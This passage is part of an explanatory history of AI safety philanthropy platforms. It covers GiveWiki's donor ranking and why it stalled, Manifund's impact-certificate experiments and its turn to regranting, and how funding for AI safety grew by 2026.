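In the discussion under *AI Safety Impact Markets*, Drescher estimated that if donors followed through on 10% of the $391,000, about 50 projects would share $39,100, an average of less than $800 each. She thought the top projects might hope for more than $10,000 and the least popular could probably expect nothing. A founder who believed that only the top three or so projects would benefit had even less reason to make an effort.

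Drescher concluded that founders would not consider a change worthwhile if it took a few hours of work. Conference organisers, for example, would not design a feedback survey or ask speakers for permission to share recordings, although evaluators needed this sort of evidence. She expected founders to start doing such work if the platform attracted more than 100 donors with over $1 million between them.

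Growth in the autumn did not bring that point closer for the average project, because the number of projects grew faster than the budgets. In November, Drescher reported 106 projects and $700,000, which comes to about $660 per project by the same calculation.

None of these announcements gave a total for the money the platform had moved. In December Drescher asked donors to name the ranking as their reason when they registered a gift, so the team could track its impact. By then, more than 50 donors had said they wanted to follow the recommendations.

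The clearest example of a user is Colbourn, whom Drescher described as one of the site's biggest donors. He was looking for projects that campaigned for a pause in AI development, mostly through public outreach. Drescher mentioned him in reply to the worry that the platform would favour work whose results were easy to measure. Evaluators could confirm from newspaper photographs that a protest had taken place, but they could hardly tell how many people it had reached or what those people took from it. She admitted that his involvement was partly luck, because he happened to be interested in new ways of funding. He also knew what kind of work he wanted to fund and was already in touch with some of the people starting it. He seems to have used the site mainly as a directory, so his case is little evidence that donors would follow strangers with high scores.

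### The retreat

In December 2023, Drescher was still planning to require projects to enter and update their fundraising goals the next year in order to appear in the ranking. Early in 2024 she wrote in a forum comment that the team had found hardly any donors or grantmakers willing to use the system. Most of the grantmakers it knew had lost their funding when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Others wanted to wait until the system was mature, and many smaller donors needed no help finding excellent projects that were short of money. The team would keep the platform running, but would probably have to wait for another "funding overhang", when grantmakers have more money than they can find opportunities for.

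The comment about smaller donors is the most damaging, because the team had designed the site for them. In her talk, Drescher had described AI safety projects struggling to raise even $2,000. But when projects are that short of money, donors can easily find a good one without help, because almost every project they have heard of needs funds. The collapse of FTX made projects more eager for a platform like GiveWiki but made donors less interested, and the platform couldn't help projects without donors.

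Any single grantmaker could reasonably wait for the system to mature, but this left the team stuck. The rankings could not improve without more registered donations, and people would register their donations only if somebody with money used the rankings.

Neither Drescher nor GoodX appears to have announced that the site closed, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains it. In one version of her forum profile, Drescher describes herself as a cofounder of GiveWiki and asks for funding and marketing advice for GoodX. In another, apparently later, she describes a mental health product based on Google's Gemini model. In what seems to be the most recent, she is looking for grantmaking roles in AI safety. She has probably moved on from GiveWiki as her main work, though that doesn't mean the site has closed.

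### Manifund's first certificate market

Manifund kept the tradable certificates that Drescher's team had given up. Its co-founder Austin Chen had bought shares alongside that team in the 2022 contest. The charity behind Manifund began with a $500,000 grant from the Future Fund, meant to let users of Chen's prediction market, Manifold, donate their winnings. In early 2023, Chen and Rachel Weinberg built a marketplace for certificates in less than two weeks. Investors bid for shares in an auction, and a project went ahead if the bids reached its minimum. Manifund then let accredited investors trade the shares.

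Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), promised at least $20,000 to buy successful projects related to forecasting. According to the blog's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. About six months later, five judges valued the results, and the median valuations for each project added up to $21,125. Only one project had made money for its investor. Benjamin Cosman had paid $300 for the whole certificate of a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. The teacher expected about ten students and got sixty. The judges valued the course at $7,500, all of which went to Cosman because the teacher had kept no share.

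Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two other projects they especially liked, a student forecasting tournament and a tool for sizing bets on Manifold. This brought the total to about $31,000 and the number of profitable projects to three.

Alexander rated the trial 4 out of 10, mainly because he and Chen disagreed with the investors' choices. The best-funded project used $8,000 to subsidise markets on Polymarket, a real-money prediction site, but the judges saw little need for the subsidy. The founder of the Base Rate Times, a news site built around prediction markets, had valued it at $20,000, but nobody invested. He built it with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000.

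In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Chen rated the trial more favourably, at 6 out of 10. He pointed out that a relative of the founder had supplied $7,400 of the Polymarket money, so that investment was weak evidence about investors' judgement. He also wondered whether early projects would do better if one organisation chose them carefully than in a competitive market. He suspected that the rule admitting only accredited investors had kept out people with good judgement.

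Devansh Mehta was building a certificate market for investigative journalism in India, which was still unfinished when the judges met. One judge recommended $50,000, but the median recommendation was $1,000. Alexander admitted that the judges had to predict the project's future, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. He offered Mehta and his main investor either $1,000 immediately or up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded.

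### The turn to regranting

While the founders worked on their projects, Manifund had little to do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested copying its regranting programme. In May 2023, Manifund met an anonymous donor, "D", who wanted to spend about $1.5 million on regranting. Five experts received budgets of up to about $400,000 each, and Manifund gave eleven more people about $50,000 each from its own funds.

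Regranting soon far exceeded certificate funding. Manifund's review of 2023 reported $2.012 million in grants and $45,000 in certificate funding for the year. Several of the experts in the regranting programme were too busy to look for projects and left much of their money unspent until the last weeks of the year. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was an exception and made nine grants. In September, D thought the grants were somewhat better than expected.

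Manifund also let anyone post a proposal for the public to fund. About forty individual donors gave a total of $95,000, including one gift of $25,000. If GiveWiki had moved 10% of its October budgets, the sum would have been about $61,000. Compared with Manifund's total, Drescher's estimate does not look pessimistic, nor the sum especially disappointing for a site of that kind.

Manifund had hoped that good grants would encourage the public to add money to the regrantors' budgets, but very few people did. Donors preferred to choose specific projects. GiveWiki differed in that its donors would have chosen their own projects, but Drescher's plan still relied on them taking guidance from people with good records.

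### Opening the market to everyone

For the 2024 round of Alexander's grants programme, Manifund dropped the restriction to accredited investors. Munn (2024) explained in *Retro funder profile & Manifund team recs* that investors would receive any profits in charitable dollars, which they could donate anywhere but not withdraw. Five funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, expressed interest in buying successful certificates. Together they usually gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year.

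The funders would value a success based on the grant they would have made in advance. If a fund would give $20,000 to a planned conference with a 50% chance of success, it would pay $40,000 for the certificate once the conference had succeeded. An investor could therefore study a fund's past grants to guess what it might pay.

Even so, few investors took part. Manifund's *Q1 Retro* (2024) reported that Alexander had given $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, while investors had put about $50,000 into 12 others. The investors had a weaker selection because they could choose only projects he had not already funded. Halfway through, Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave most of them $500 each of a donor's money to invest. They helped allocate about $17,000 and mostly enjoyed it, but some found the auctions and valuations extremely confusing, and others disliked being encouraged to seek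 a profit.

A smaller market for projects that would benefit Manifold paid out $16,000 to 12 projects. The best of them had raised nothing from investors in advance, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. Drescher's 2022 contest had the same weakness, because most of its entries were old posts. By spring 2024, Manifund was "less excited" about certificates and had not found a case in which they led to better funding decisions.

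### Lost funding, legal limits or scale

Chen returned to the subject in 2026, after nobody signed up for a conference session he had proposed on the future of impact markets. He wrote that small trials had not been worth the complication. People who can judge early projects as well as a good angel investor are scarce, and coordinating investors, founders and final buyers is expensive. He still considered impact markets the best system known for coordinating philanthropy at scale, and thought that language models might make unusual assets cheaper to price.

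Manifund's experience makes the legal explanation for GiveWiki's troubles look weak. Manifund found two ways to keep certificates tradable but struggled to find investors under either. Charitable dollars rule out personal profit, so the trials cannot show how many investors a fully legal market that allowed it would attract. Drescher would have needed to spend heavily on lawyers to find out.

Lost funding explains more, since the two funders Drescher had lined up lost most of their money. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because D was ready to spend $1.5 million only six months after FTX collapsed. D wanted to choose capable people and give them money, which is much simpler than waiting for a scoring system to identify them. It probably mattered a great deal that a regrantor received a budget, while a GiveWiki scout had to spend their own savings for a chance to influence others.

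Chen's explanation, that the trials were too small, fits both organisations but is hard to test. If a market works only once it is large, a failed small trial is not evidence against it, and nobody has a good reason to fund a large trial. Manifund has responded by building a demonstration with imaginary shares, using past donations to five AI safety organisations.

In the demonstration, each charity starts with a million shares and sells new ones to its donors every year. The new shares make up a fifth of the total in the first year, a sixth in the second, a seventh in the third, and so on. If a charity raises $1 million in its first year, its value in the model is $5 million. If it raises $1.5 million in the second, its value rises to $9 million, and a first-year donation of $200,000 is now worth $300,000.

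The formula fixes each year's sale at 250,000 shares, so the share price depends only on how much the charity raised that year. A donor's return is the growth in the charity's annual fundraising since the donation. The demonstration values a $343,000 gift made in 2022 to MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, at more than $4 million, because MATS now raises about twelve times as much a year as it did then.

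Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Jaan Tallinn top the demonstration's donor ranking. They also topped GiveWiki's full ranking in 2023, although GiveWiki used evaluators and a different formula. Like GiveWiki, Manifund struggled with incomplete donation records, even for five well-known organisations. Manifund next hopes to let people trade the shares with play money, and eventually to persuade charities to raise real funds this way.

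### Whether the money has returned

By late 2026, AI safety funders had far more money than when Drescher scaled back. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, gives rough figures for 13 of them. These total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice. Coefficient Giving expected to go from $409 million to $1 billion, though the $1 billion also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, expected to go from nothing to $250 million.

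Besides more money, Drescher was waiting for grantmakers to have trouble finding opportunities. There are signs of this among the largest funders. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving called for founders to start new AI safety organisations and offered funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million, which suggests that it could not find enough existing organisations to support. But there was clearly no shortage of people asking for small sums. A fund for research on corrigibility, which aims to make AI systems accept correction, supported only eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, sharing $132,000 among them, though many of the others may have had weak proposals.

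A revived GiveWiki would also face competitors that barely existed in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now has about 40 people who can each make quick grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and any project that receives such a grant qualifies for the fund's next main round. Lightcone Commons, a joint grantmaking platform announced in July 2026, gives invited people money for immediate grants. If a later round supports the same project, the platform repays the early grant out of the first money allocated to that project.

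Lightcone's arrangement resembles a seed investor selling to a retro funder, except that the early backer can get the money back but not make a profit. It needs no certificate or public score. People with good judgement can now back projects early with somebody else's money, so GiveWiki would have to give them a reason to use their own.
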